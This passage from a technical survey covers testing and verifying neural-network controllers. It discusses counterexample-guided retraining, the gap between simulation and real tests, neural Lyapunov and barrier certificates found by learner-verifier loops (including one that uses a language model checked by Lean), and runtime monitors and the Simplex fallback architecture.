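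The test runs came from the same Scenic program as most of the new training images, so the 86% success rate is weak evidence of how the system would perform at other airports. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

### Counterexamples as training data

Training on counterexamples came before the TaxiNet study. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues applied it to squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in road pictures. Their generator pasted one to three cars onto a photograph of a road and varied the cars' positions, the brightness and other settings. They trained the network on 1,500 such pictures. On ordinary test pictures, its *precision* (the share of its boxes that were correct) and *recall* (the share of cars it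 found) were both above 98%.

The researchers then searched the same generator for pictures on which either measure fell below 75%. On test sets of these counterexamples, average precision was between 37% and 74%. Adding 750 other counterexamples to the training set raised average precision by 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on the sampler. Standard augmentation, in which they cropped, flipped or blurred existing pictures, raised it by only 4.9 points.

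This comparison doesn't isolate the value of counterexamples, because the new pictures showed new scenes while the standard method reused old ones. A fairer test would add 750 fresh random pictures, but the reported comparison doesn't include that test. The TaxiNet experiment did, and the random scenes did better than the selected failures.

The 2018 experiment also gave evidence that fixing some failures can bring back others. The team ran the loop several times, adding new counterexamples in each round. After two rounds, the best network had a precision of 86.5% on the first round's counterexamples. All four networks trained in the third round did worse on these pictures, with precision between 71.1% and 83.8%, although their training data still included counterexamples from the first round. Their precision on ordinary test pictures stayed above 98%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed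 the decline.

Dreossi and colleagues also looked for patterns in the failures. They concluded, for example, that the network missed white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. But this combination appeared only 13 times in 500 counterexamples, which is weak evidence for an explanation. The patterns were more useful for guiding the search. When the sampler concentrated on them, it found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. Training on 250 of these pictures gave results similar to training on 750 from the other samplers.

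Newer evidence shows that a learner may see many counterexamples and still learn the wrong rule from them. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, asked language models to write programs that predict how a simulated object moves, given a sample of movements and a description that left out one rule. When the missing rule was a wall or a stop at a fixed position and the sample included contacts with it, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts.

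When the rule was a two-dimensional region in which objects freeze, the models failed to recover it in all 156 attempts. They mostly wrote a simple threshold in one direction instead. In one version of the experiment, a three-line calculation recovered the region from every sample, so the data were sufficient and the models failed to generalise from them.

A loop of simulation and retraining ends when time runs out or the results look good enough. If a verifier replaces the simulator, the loop can end in a proof. Seshia and colleagues accept that retraining can't remove every counterexample, and use the remaining ones to train monitors for the running system.

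### From the simulator to the track

A simulated failure matters only if the real machine can fail in the same way. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether simulated results held for a real self-driving car. They simulated 1,294 cases from a Scenic program and repeated seven of them on a test track, in 23 runs. Five of the eight runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one collision. Fourteen of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

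Simulation therefore helped pick out dangerous cases, but the sample is small. Five failures in eight runs would be compatible with a true recurrence rate of about 24% to 91%, even if the runs were independent. Several runs repeated the same case, so the real uncertainty is larger.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, October 2026) found that simulation erred mainly by missing real failures. The study searched over pixels for patches of noise that would disturb the steering of a small, camera-guided wheeled robot across many different pictures. In trials on the real robot, 95% of the patches that had caused a failure in simulation also caused one in reality. But simulation had caught only 67% of the patches that made the real robot fail, and the other 28 had looked harmless.

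The two studies used different machines and chose their cases differently, so nobody can combine their figures into a general rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that developers may be able to tolerate simulated failures that never occur on the road, but a real hazard that simulation misses can be catastrophic.

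How far a simulator can be trusted also depends on what is being tested. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with people who test self-driving systems at several companies. They said a simulator can be adequate for planning and control but unsuitable for perception. Two of them named lighting and shadows among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. This makes results like the TaxiNet diagnosis harder to transfer to the real world, because both the fault and its explanation depend on how X-Plane renders shadows.

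Real measurements can also expose faults in the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a controller for manoeuvres such as the J-turn, where a failed attempt can roll the vehicle over. The researchers used simulation to choose where a real trial would be least risky, ran the trial there, and compared the results. The geometry of the turn carried over directly, but the rate of rotation carried over only after they corrected for speed, since the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and roll were also physically inconsistent with each other, which the researchers could not have found from either dataset alone.

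Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for simulators. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. These samples give only about 83% confidence, so the simulator fails. Zhao and colleagues warn that even a simulator with the right overall rate may produce different failures from those on the road.

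### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tool draws n scenes independently from a fixed distribution and every run passes. If the true failure rate for that distribution is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 4,000 passing runs the bound is 0.075%, and a bound of one failure in a million runs takes about 3 million passing runs.

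The bound applies only to the distribution the tool sampled. For the car with the automatic gearbox, random sampling found no violation in up to 15,000 simulations, which gives a bound of about 0.02%. This may well be correct for random pedal movements, but a driver who holds the accelerator down violates the requirement every time. On five more of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested, random sampling also found no violation, while the best tool found one in all ten attempts, needing an average of 1 to 192 simulations depending on the requirement.

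Aguilar Martín shows how a system's own planner can steer it into untested cases. In one experiment, a program that predicts the motion of a cart leaves out a wall. Random driving rarely reaches the wall, so the program can pass a test based on random runs. A planner that relies on the program steers for a large reward on the far side of the wall, and the cart gets stuck at the wall in every episode. Only about 2% of the planner's queries fell in the region that the random test provably covered.

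An optimiser that finds nothing gives no such bound, because it chooses each run based on the earlier ones. Dreossi and colleagues suggested treating the growing time needed to find counterexamples as an informal measure of assurance. Their first round of counterexamples took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50. But search time depends on the sampler as well as the network. In their experiment, a better-informed sampler found three times as many failures as random sampling in the same number of tries. A long search that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence if the same tool has quickly found known failures in similar systems.

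To estimate the failure rate in actual use, Zhao and colleagues multiply the failure rate for each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then add the results. Developers often don't know these frequencies, which also change as roads do. The same calculation shows why repairing many failures can leave the overall rate almost unchanged if those failures rarely occur in use. They cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average.

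Their simplest model of testing also assumes that a repair removes one failure without creating others. The TaxiNet and squeezeDet results make this doubtful for neural networks, so after retraining, engineers have to repeat the tests the network passed before as well as the ones it failed.

### Whether this is a formal method

Fremont, Kim and colleagues describe their track-testing approach as based on formal methods, with good reason. The specification has an exact meaning, and a program checks whether a run violates it. A Scenic program defines exactly which scenes the test covers, so another team can rerun or criticise it. A simulated run that violates the specification disproves the claim that the simulated system is safe, just as a verifier's counterexample would.

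Falsification can never establish that a property holds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe it as more widely applicable than formal approaches such as model checking, but with weaker guarantees. The simulator may also lack a precise mathematical description, and its results can change with the rendering software. Parts of the specification can be informal too. Chang and colleagues, for example, use a cost function to score how well a car keeps to the centre of its lane, but set no threshold for passing.

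The label seems fair when the search finds a failure, because anyone with the simulator can replay the run and check it against the formula. When the search finds nothing, "testing" is more accurate. The formula still defines what counts as a failure, but confidence in the system depends on the choice of scenes, the strength of the search and the accuracy of the simulator.

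## Controllers and certificates built by a learner and a verifier

If a verifier replaces the simulator, retraining repeatedly on the verifier's counterexamples can produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets its specification.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) divides a proof that a system has a desired property into two parts, a proof rule and a certificate. The *proof rule* is a list of conditions, together with a theorem that a system has the property if some function meets those conditions for it. The *certificate* is a function that meets them. Mathematicians prove the theorem once, so the task for each new system is to find a certificate.

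A certificate's conditions usually compare each state only with what happens next, but they establish a property for runs of any length, whereas reachability analysis normally stops at a fixed horizon. Most proof rules give sufficient but not necessary conditions, so failing to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a machine settles at a chosen resting state, such as a drone hovering in place. It works like a measure of energy that falls at every step. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the function V must meet two conditions:

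- V is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

Each step then removes at least a fraction κ of V, so V shrinks towards zero and the machine approaches rest.

Verifiers check these conditions only over a box of states, and a step can satisfy them yet leave the box. Suppose V(x, y) = x² + 100y², and x and y both range from −1 to 1. A step from (0, 0.9) to (5, 0) lowers V from 81 to 25, but the new state is outside the box, where the verifier has checked nothing. Li and colleagues address this by choosing a level ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V is at least ρ, or that V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. A run that starts in the box with V below ρ then stays there forever.

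For machines that move continuously, the second condition limits the rate of change of V instead. Making a neural network meet the conditions exactly at the resting state is hard, so engineers usually exclude a small region around it. The proof then shows that every run enters a small region and stays there, which is slightly weaker than proving that it settles at a point.

A *barrier certificate* proves a safety property. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions on a function B of the state:

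- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, it is falling.

To reach an unsafe state, a run would have to carry B upwards through zero, and the third condition makes that impossible.

The braking car has a barrier certificate, B = v²/14 − d, where v is the speed and d the distance to the obstacle. B is positive if the car is still moving when d reaches zero, which is the unsafe case. Full braking lowers v by 7.93 metres per second every second, so B changes at the rate −(7.93/7)v + v, or about −0.13v, which is negative as long as the car moves. A car that starts with d at least v²/14 therefore never hits the obstacle, provided it brakes fully whenever B reaches zero. While B is negative, the controller may apply any braking command.

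This certificate is more conservative than necessary. At 30 metres per second, it requires a distance of 64 metres, although the car can stop in 57.

### A loop with three guesses

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches for the controller, the certificate or both. A learner proposes a candidate that works on all the examples collected so far. A verifier then checks the candidate on every state. If a counterexample exists, the verifier returns it and the learner adds it to the examples.

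Suppose the state x is a number between −1 and 1 and the next state is x³ + u. The controller is u = −kx and the Lyapunov function is V(x) = x², which leaves only k for the learner to choose. The next state is x³ − kx = x(x² − k), so V falls at a nonzero x exactly when x² − k lies strictly between −1 and 1.

1. The learner starts with k = 0. The state x = 1 then stays at 1, V does not fall, and the verifier returns x = 1.
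2. Any k between 0 and 2 works at x = 1, and the learner tries 1.2. This moves 1 to −0.2, so V drops from 1 to 0.04. But it moves 0.1 to −0.119, so V rises from 0.01 to about 0.014. The verifier returns x = 0.1.
3. The two counterexamples together leave the values of k between 0 and 1.01, and the learner tries 0.5. Now x² − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for every x in the region. Each step at least halves the distance from zero, so V falls to at most a quarter of its value, and the verifier has a proof.

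The examples alone could not have settled the matter. With k = 1.005, V falls at both 1 and 0.1 but rises at 0.05.

When the learner is a neural network, researchers use a loss function that penalises each violation on the examples, and they try to train the network until the loss is zero, meaning it works on all of them. A single new example among thousands has little influence on training, so researchers usually add a cluster of points around each counterexample.

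### When the loop ends

If the learner may choose only from a finite list, the loop must end. Suppose k must be a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 2, which gives 21 candidates. Every counterexample eliminates at least the candidate that produced it, so after at most 21 rounds the learner has either a correct value or proof that the list contains none. Good counterexamples shorten the search. Here, x = 1 and x = 0.1 together eliminate all 11 wrong values.

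With infinitely many candidates, the loop can run forever even when many of them are correct. In the example, every k above 0 and up to 1 is correct. Once the verifier has returned a small number x, the learner is restricted only to values of k below 1 + x². If the learner always picks a value between 1 and that limit, the verifier can always return a smaller x. A learner that picks the middle of the remaining range would choose 0.505 in the third round and finish.

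Susmit Jha and Sanjit Seshia asked in *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) whether choosing better counterexamples would help. They later placed CEGIS in a wider theory of *oracle-guided synthesis*, in which a learner queries an oracle, such as a verifier, and learns from the answers. One of their variants always returns the smallest counterexample. They proved that this does not let CEGIS solve more problems, although it may change how quickly the loop finishes. For k = 1.2, the counterexample 0.4 rules out only values of k from 1.16 upwards, while 0.1 rules out everything from 1.01.

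In another variant, the verifier returns only counterexamples no larger than the examples the learner has already seen. This variant and ordinary CEGIS can each solve some problems that the other cannot. For finite lists of candidates, Jha and Seshia related the number of rounds to the *teaching dimension*, the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to give for the learner to identify the right candidate.

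The argument for finite lists also assumes that the learner never returns to a refuted candidate. Neural network training does not guarantee this. For example, squeezeDet got worse on old counterexamples that were still in its training data. Counterexample-guided repair alternates between verifying a trained network and retraining it on the counterexamples until it meets its specification. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter proved that this process terminates for simpler models such as linear regression and showed that it can fail to terminate in a general setting. They left the question open for neural networks.

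The loop also fails if the learner searches a class of functions that contains no valid certificate. In 2026, Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons presented a polynomial system with two state variables that is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A learner restricted to polynomials could search forever on this system, which is one reason to use neural networks instead.

### From neural Lyapunov control to Fossil

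Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao introduced *neural Lyapunov control* in 2019. Their learner trained a controller and a neural network V at the same time, and a logic solver searched for states that violated the Lyapunov conditions. The method could prove stability for larger sets of starting states than standard techniques could, though it left out a small region around the resting state.

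In 2021, Abate and his colleagues at Oxford released Fossil, which made the approach available as general software. To find Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates and certificates for several related properties, Fossil trains a small network and passes it to a logic solver to check. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran it on 13 barrier problems with two to nine state variables, ten times each from different random starting weights. The table gives averages for six of the problems.

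| Problem | State variables | Rounds of training and verification | Time | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo (linear) | 4 | 4.9 | 9.9 s | 100% |
| Peruffo (linear) | 6 | 11.2 | 12.2 s | 70% |
| Peruffo (linear) | 8 | 17.4 | 47.7 s | 80% |
| Darboux (polynomial) | 2 | 8.3 | 5.7 s | 90% |
| Exponential (non-polynomial) | 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 s | 100% |
| Ratschan (non-polynomial) | 9 | 1.0 | 1.6 s | 100% |

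Within the Peruffo family, problems with more variables took more rounds, but the number of variables is a poor predictor of rounds across families. The nine-variable problem needed one round, while the two-variable Darboux problem needed eight. Each round can also involve a lot of work, with up to 1,000 passes of training.

The verification step limits how large the networks can be. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* that logic solvers check the exact nonlinear conditions and slow down as the network or the number of state variables grows. The paper replaces these conditions with linear bounds that are slightly stricter but much easier to check.

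A barrier condition in continuous time involves both a network's output and the slope of that output, but ordinary bound propagation covers only the output. Vertovec and colleagues write the slope as a product with one factor per layer, bound each factor and combine the bounds. Where the combined bound is too loose, they divide the region and repeat. They verified larger networks this way than solver-based tools could.

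### Platoons, drones and microgrids

A platoon of 50 vehicles has far too many state variables for a single certificate of this kind. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one small Lyapunov function per vehicle. The goal is *string stability*, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along the chain. Without it, light braking by one driver can force the tenth to stop.

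The condition requires that after each step, a vehicle's V is at most a weighted sum of its own V and its neighbours' V before the step, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights must add up to less than 1, so without disturbances the largest V in the platoon shrinks at every step, however many vehicles there are. The learner trains the weights together with the functions, and also adjusts the controllers while keeping them close to the original ones.

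The loop ended after two rounds for a platoon, three for a drone formation and six for a microgrid, a small electricity network. Training and verifying everything took about 30 minutes for 10 vehicles and exceeded the four-hour limit for 50. Vehicles with identical dynamics and identically arranged neighbours can share a certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one of each type. This shortcut reduced the 50-vehicle case to about 18 minutes, and it handled 20 drones in 20 minutes and a 50-unit microgrid in 18. These times depend on how repetitive the system is, so 50 different vehicles would not benefit in the same way.

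Simulations suggest that the new controllers are also better in practice. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the platoon with a slow wave in speed and measured how much it grew from one vehicle to the next. The original controller amplified a wave of 7 metres per second by a factor of up to 4.6, while the retrained one kept the factor at 0.993.

### Certificates for random systems

When wind gusts or sensor noise make the next state random, few useful functions decrease at every step. A certificate can instead use a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its current value. To prove safety, one looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and is a supermartingale along the system's runs. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the initial state.

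Suppose a robot's tracking error either doubles or drops to zero at each step, with equal probability, and errors of 10 centimetres or more are unsafe. The expected next error equals the current one, so B can be the error divided by 10 centimetres. If the error starts at 1 centimetre, B is 0.1, so the probability of ever reaching the unsafe range is at most 10%. The exact probability is 6.25%, because the error has to double four times in a row to reach that range.

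A similar certificate covers liveness. If the expected value of a non-negative function V falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step outside a target region, the system reaches the target with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average, where x₀ is the starting state. Abate lists further rules for reaching a target while avoiding danger, for repeatedly returning to a region, and for a broad class of temporal specifications. The learner can work much as before, but the verifier has to bound the function's average over all random outcomes instead of its value at a single next state.

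### Training on the verifier's bounds

Li and colleagues object that CEGIS training typically needs specially designed starting weights and that the resulting network may be hard to verify. The second problem appears even in the small example, where a controller with k = 1 is correct but lowers V by only 0.02% at x = 0.01. CEGIS accepts any candidate that has no counterexample, however narrow its margin. A verifier with slightly loose bounds would have to divide the region many times to confirm this controller.

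They recommend certified training, which improves the verifier's bound and also makes image classifiers easier to verify. In the example, x² lies between 0 and 1, so x² − k lies between −k and 1 − k. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from zero by at most the larger of |k| and |1 − k|. A learner that reduces this bound moves k to 0.5, whether k starts at 0 or 1.2. The bound is then also 0.5, which itself proves that each step at least halves the distance from zero.

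This works for neural networks because tools such as α,β-CROWN compute linear bounds with ordinary matrix operations, so training can follow the bounds' gradient. The learner keeps a list of boxes that together cover the region and adds a penalty for each box in which the bound fails to prove the condition. It splits boxes whose bounds are too loose, and it can also use counterexamples. Li and colleagues report that, for a model of a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions, verifying the resulting network was five times faster than verifying one trained with CEGIS. This figure comes from a single system and does not measure how often each method succeeds.

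Kranzlmüller and colleagues drop the separate verification step. Their loss sums the amounts by which the computed bounds violate the three barrier conditions, so a loss of zero proves that the network is a barrier certificate. The third condition is the hardest to handle because the set of states where B is zero changes with the network's weights. At each training step, the method divides the state space, discards the pieces where B cannot be zero, and bounds the rate of change of B on the rest.

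The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of the 13 problems, with average times per problem ranging from 0.5 to 19 seconds. It was faster than Fossil on nine problems and slower on four. It took 1.0 second on the eight-variable linear problem, where Fossil took 47.7, but 19 seconds on the exponential problem, where Fossil took 0.1.

The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each problem. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared three designs on the exponential problem, the single-layer network never succeeded within 10,000 training steps, and the deepest succeeded in between zero and nine of ten runs, depending on how finely the method divided the state space. Certified training may therefore replace the search for good starting weights with a search for a good network design. The networks compared had at most ten neurons per layer, so it is hard to tell from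 these results how well the method would work with large ones. Since no second program checks the result, an error in the code that computes the bounds could go unnoticed.

### Certificates from a language model

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the learner instead of a network in training. The model proposes certificates and controllers as ordinary formulas. Its mistakes do not affect the validity of the proofs, because a candidate is accepted only after other programs have proved every condition.

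LLM2Cert first tests each condition on sampled states and sends any violation back to the language model. It then passes most of the remaining conditions to logic solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds each. If a solver neither proves a condition nor returns a counterexample, LLM2Cert sends the condition to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every proof step. The language model writes the proof but cannot change the statement, and it uses Lean's error messages in its next attempt. If no proof succeeds, the language model proposes a new certificate, up to a total of five.

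One of the systems has two state variables and a cosine in its equations. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the barrier, together with a controller that pushes both variables towards zero. Logic solvers quickly proved that the commands stay within their limits, that the starting states lie inside the circle, and that the unsafe disc lies outside it.

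The remaining condition is that the state always moves inwards when it is on the circle. Only one of the four solvers could handle a cosine on an unbounded region, and it ran out of time. The third attempt to prove the condition in Lean succeeded. The proof bounds each part of the inward rate on the circle. The controller contributes at least 1, a term that couples the two variables subtracts at most 0.7, and the term with the cosine is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

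Cao and colleagues assembled 105 test problems and found proofs for 81 of them, 63 without any feedback to the language model. A version with only logic solvers solved 57 problems, and one with only Lean solved 60. In a second test, on the 81 finished certificates, the two kinds of checker complemented each other. Logic solvers confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, averaging under two seconds each, while Lean confirmed 30, averaging more than eight minutes each. For the 40 non-polynomial systems, the solvers confirmed 18 certificates and Lean confirmed 34.

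The language model repaired far more failed Lean proofs when it was given error messages. The team had it retry 26 conditions whose first proof had failed. It repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the messages also located the error and suggested relevant lemmas.

Five earlier methods, including Fossil, together supported 51 of the problems and solved 19 by their own standards, which may leave out the region around the resting state or accept a small numerical tolerance. Only 11 of these 19 certificates passed the exact conditions, while LLM2Cert solved 40 of the 51 problems. Fossil solved 8 of the 49 problems it supported, far fewer than its results on Kranzlmüller and colleagues' problems would suggest. Abate, who helped develop Fossil, is also an author of LLM2Cert, so unfamiliarity with the tool probably doesn't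 explain the difference. The test problems probably matter more, since many have properties that earlier benchmarks excluded.

Eighty of the 105 problems come from published work, so the language model's training data may include some of the certificates. This could inflate the success rate, but it would not weaken any proof. LLM2Cert solved 8 of the 14 newly constructed problems, all of which have many state variables.

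LLM2Cert's 81 certificates also depend on the checkers being correct. Logic solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the certificates, and LLM2Cert accepts their answers without a separately checked proof. Lean's core program checked the other 43 conditions and the general theorems that connect the conditions to stability and safety.

### What a certificate assumes about the dynamics

The barrier for the braking car holds only if full braking slows the car at more than 7 m/s². On a wet road that limits braking to 6 m/s², a car travelling at 25 m/s would begin full braking 45 metres from the obstacle but need 52 metres to stop. The certificate also depends on an accurate distance estimate. If the camera network overestimates the distance by 5 metres, a car travelling at 20 m/s will begin braking 23.6 metres from the obstacle but need 25.2 metres to stop.

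Some researchers derive the equations from data. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, start with a list of terms that might appear in the equations, such as x₁, sin²x₁ and e⁻ˣ¹, and leave their coefficients unknown. A short recording of one run gives enough linear equations to solve for the coefficients. In one example with two state variables and six possible terms, a run of length 7 was enough.

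They also relax the barrier conditions by letting B rise for a few steps, as long as it has come back down after k steps and its values on the unsafe states are higher than any it can reach in between. With k = 2, CEGIS took two rounds on the six-term example and produced a function that would have failed the ordinary conditions, under which B may never rise. A polynomial example with k = 3 took seven rounds.

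The proof applies to the real machine only if the list contains every term in the true equations and the recording has no noise. Both conditions hold in a simulated example, but a real machine has friction, delays and measurement errors. If a term is missing, the verifier has analysed a different system. Wooding and colleagues point to methods that allow for noise or for missing terms of limited size, but the limit must be known.

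In their work on platoons, Zhou and colleagues approximate the dynamics with a neural network and add a safety margin for its error. They measure the largest error on a grid of states, then bound the error between grid points by assuming a maximum rate of change for both the network and the true dynamics. Suppose the largest error on the grid is 0.01, the grid spacing is 0.02, and neither function changes faster than its input. The error is then at most 0.03 everywhere. If V changes by at most 5 per unit of state, the verifier must prove that V falls by an extra 0.15.

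A program can calculate the maximum rate of change of the neural networks, but Zhou and colleagues assume that engineers know the true system's maximum rate from physics. If the real rate is higher than assumed, the error between grid points can exceed the margin. The extra fall is impossible at the resting state when there is no disturbance, because V is already zero there, so the condition can hold only outside a small region around that state.

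Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, consider vehicles that receive their neighbours' positions late because of communication delays. A vehicle's V needs to meet the usual limit only when no recent value of V, its own or its neighbours', has been much larger than its current value. The proof assumes a known maximum delay between vehicles and no delay in a vehicle's own sensors or actuators.

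The verifier would also have to check every recent history the system could have, and there are far too many. Zhou, Wang and Yang therefore restrict the check to histories that the system can reach from its starting states. For systems without known equations, they suggest estimating this set from sampled runs, so the guarantee also depends on the estimate containing every history that can occur.

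## What a runtime monitor can enforce on an unverified controller

A certificate can be useful even when nobody has verified the controller. If engineers know the states from which a simple backup controller can still keep the machine safe, they can let an unverified neural network control it and have a monitor switch to the backup before it leaves those states. The first mathematical results on what such a monitor can guarantee came from research on computer security.

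### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches each step of a program and can intervene only by terminating it. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms work roughly this way. One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor terminates the program when it next tries to send a message.

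Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. His argument runs as follows:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run on its own. This excludes many rules about secrecy, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different.
2. The monitor has no access to the future. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop the program, even if some continuation would have put things right, because the program might end at that point.
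3. The monitor must stop a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation has to show up in some finite opening stretch.

Together, these conditions imply that a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It therefore can't enforce the rule that every customer who pays is eventually served. Terminating the shop's program would just ensure that the customer never gets anything.

A monitor that works by stopping the program can't enforce every safety property, as Schneider also pointed out. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program stops. It can enforce a limit of ten program steps, because a terminated program takes no more steps.

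### Monitors that hold back and insert actions

A more capable monitor can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as *edit automata* and proves that they can enforce more than safety properties. The monitor withholds the program's actions, lets the program continue as if they had taken effect, and releases them once the whole sequence satisfies the rule. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

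Suppose a rule requires any program that acts to eventually write an audit record. A monitor can enforce this rule by withholding every action until the program writes the record. If the program never writes it, none of its actions take effect, and the rule allows a run with no actions. The rule is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only halt the program could not enforce it.

Ligatti and colleagues showed that the method works for *renewal properties*, provided that the empty run is acceptable and a program can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are, so during an acceptable run the monitor can repeatedly release what it has withheld. Every safety property is a renewal property, but only some liveness properties are. For example, the rule that a program must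 eventually close every resource it opens is a liveness property but not a renewal property. A program can obey this rule and still have at least one resource open at all times, in which case the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release anything.

Holding actions back works only if the delay does no harm. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for a reply, which never comes if the monitor has held the email. They also mention actions whose effect depends on when they happen. A brake command is one, since braking two seconds late has a different effect. A monitor on a moving machine can therefore seldom hold a command back while it decides, and has to replace a dangerous one at once.

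### Why a car cannot simply be halted

If a monitor terminates the program driving a car at 20 metres per second, the car is still moving at that speed with nothing in control. Schneider's clock example illustrates the same problem. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned it into a general theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

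A runtime monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at an action the monitor can prevent. For example, it can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. But it can't enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three time units, because the violation happens when the clock ticks, and the monitor can't prevent a tick.

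A monitor cannot block a collision at the moment of impact, just as it cannot block a clock tick. The last command that could have prevented the collision came a second or more earlier. Engineers therefore replace "never hit the obstacle" with a stricter rule that forbids any command after which the fallback controller could no longer prevent a collision. A monitor can enforce this rule because only a command can violate it, and the monitor can refuse commands.

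The stricter rule depends on the *recoverable states*, those from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. It also forbids some runs that would have ended safely. For example, a driver who brakes late and stops just in time may have broken the rule, if the monitor could not have known that the driver would brake.

### The Simplex argument

The Simplex architecture backs up an unverified controller with a verified fallback. Let R be a set of recoverable states. Before deployment, engineers prove that every state in R is safe and that the fallback, once it takes over in R, keeps the system in R.

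At each check, the monitor computes all the states that the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the unverified controller does. If all of them lie in R, the controller stays in charge until the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. The proof that this works is short:

1. The machine starts in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some check and the unverified controller stays in charge. Everything it could reach before the next check lies in R, so it remains in R.
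3. Suppose instead that the fallback takes over. It does so in R and never leaves R, so the machine again remains in R.
4. In both cases the machine is in R at the next check, and the argument repeats. It never leaves R, and R contains only safe states.

The unverified controller affects the guarantee only in step 2, through the limits of what it can command. A network with random weights gets the same guarantee as a well-trained one, although the fallback would take over far more often. The guarantee still depends on the sensors and the model, as in any form of runtime assurance.

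In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Islam, Murthy and colleagues obtain R from a barrier certificate for the fallback controller. Their monitor then runs a reachability analysis over a single decision period, which is too short for the enclosure of reachable states to grow much.

### The braking car in numbers

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. With full braking, the car needs

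20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

to stop. It might seem that the fallback can wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away, but the monitor can't act between checks. In the worst case, the unverified controller accelerates as hard as it can, here at 3 metres per second squared, until the next check. In that time the car covers

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 metres

and reaches 20.3 metres per second. From that speed it needs 20.3² / 16, or about 25.76 metres, to stop. The total is 27.77 metres, so the fallback must take over at any check that finds the obstacle closer than that.

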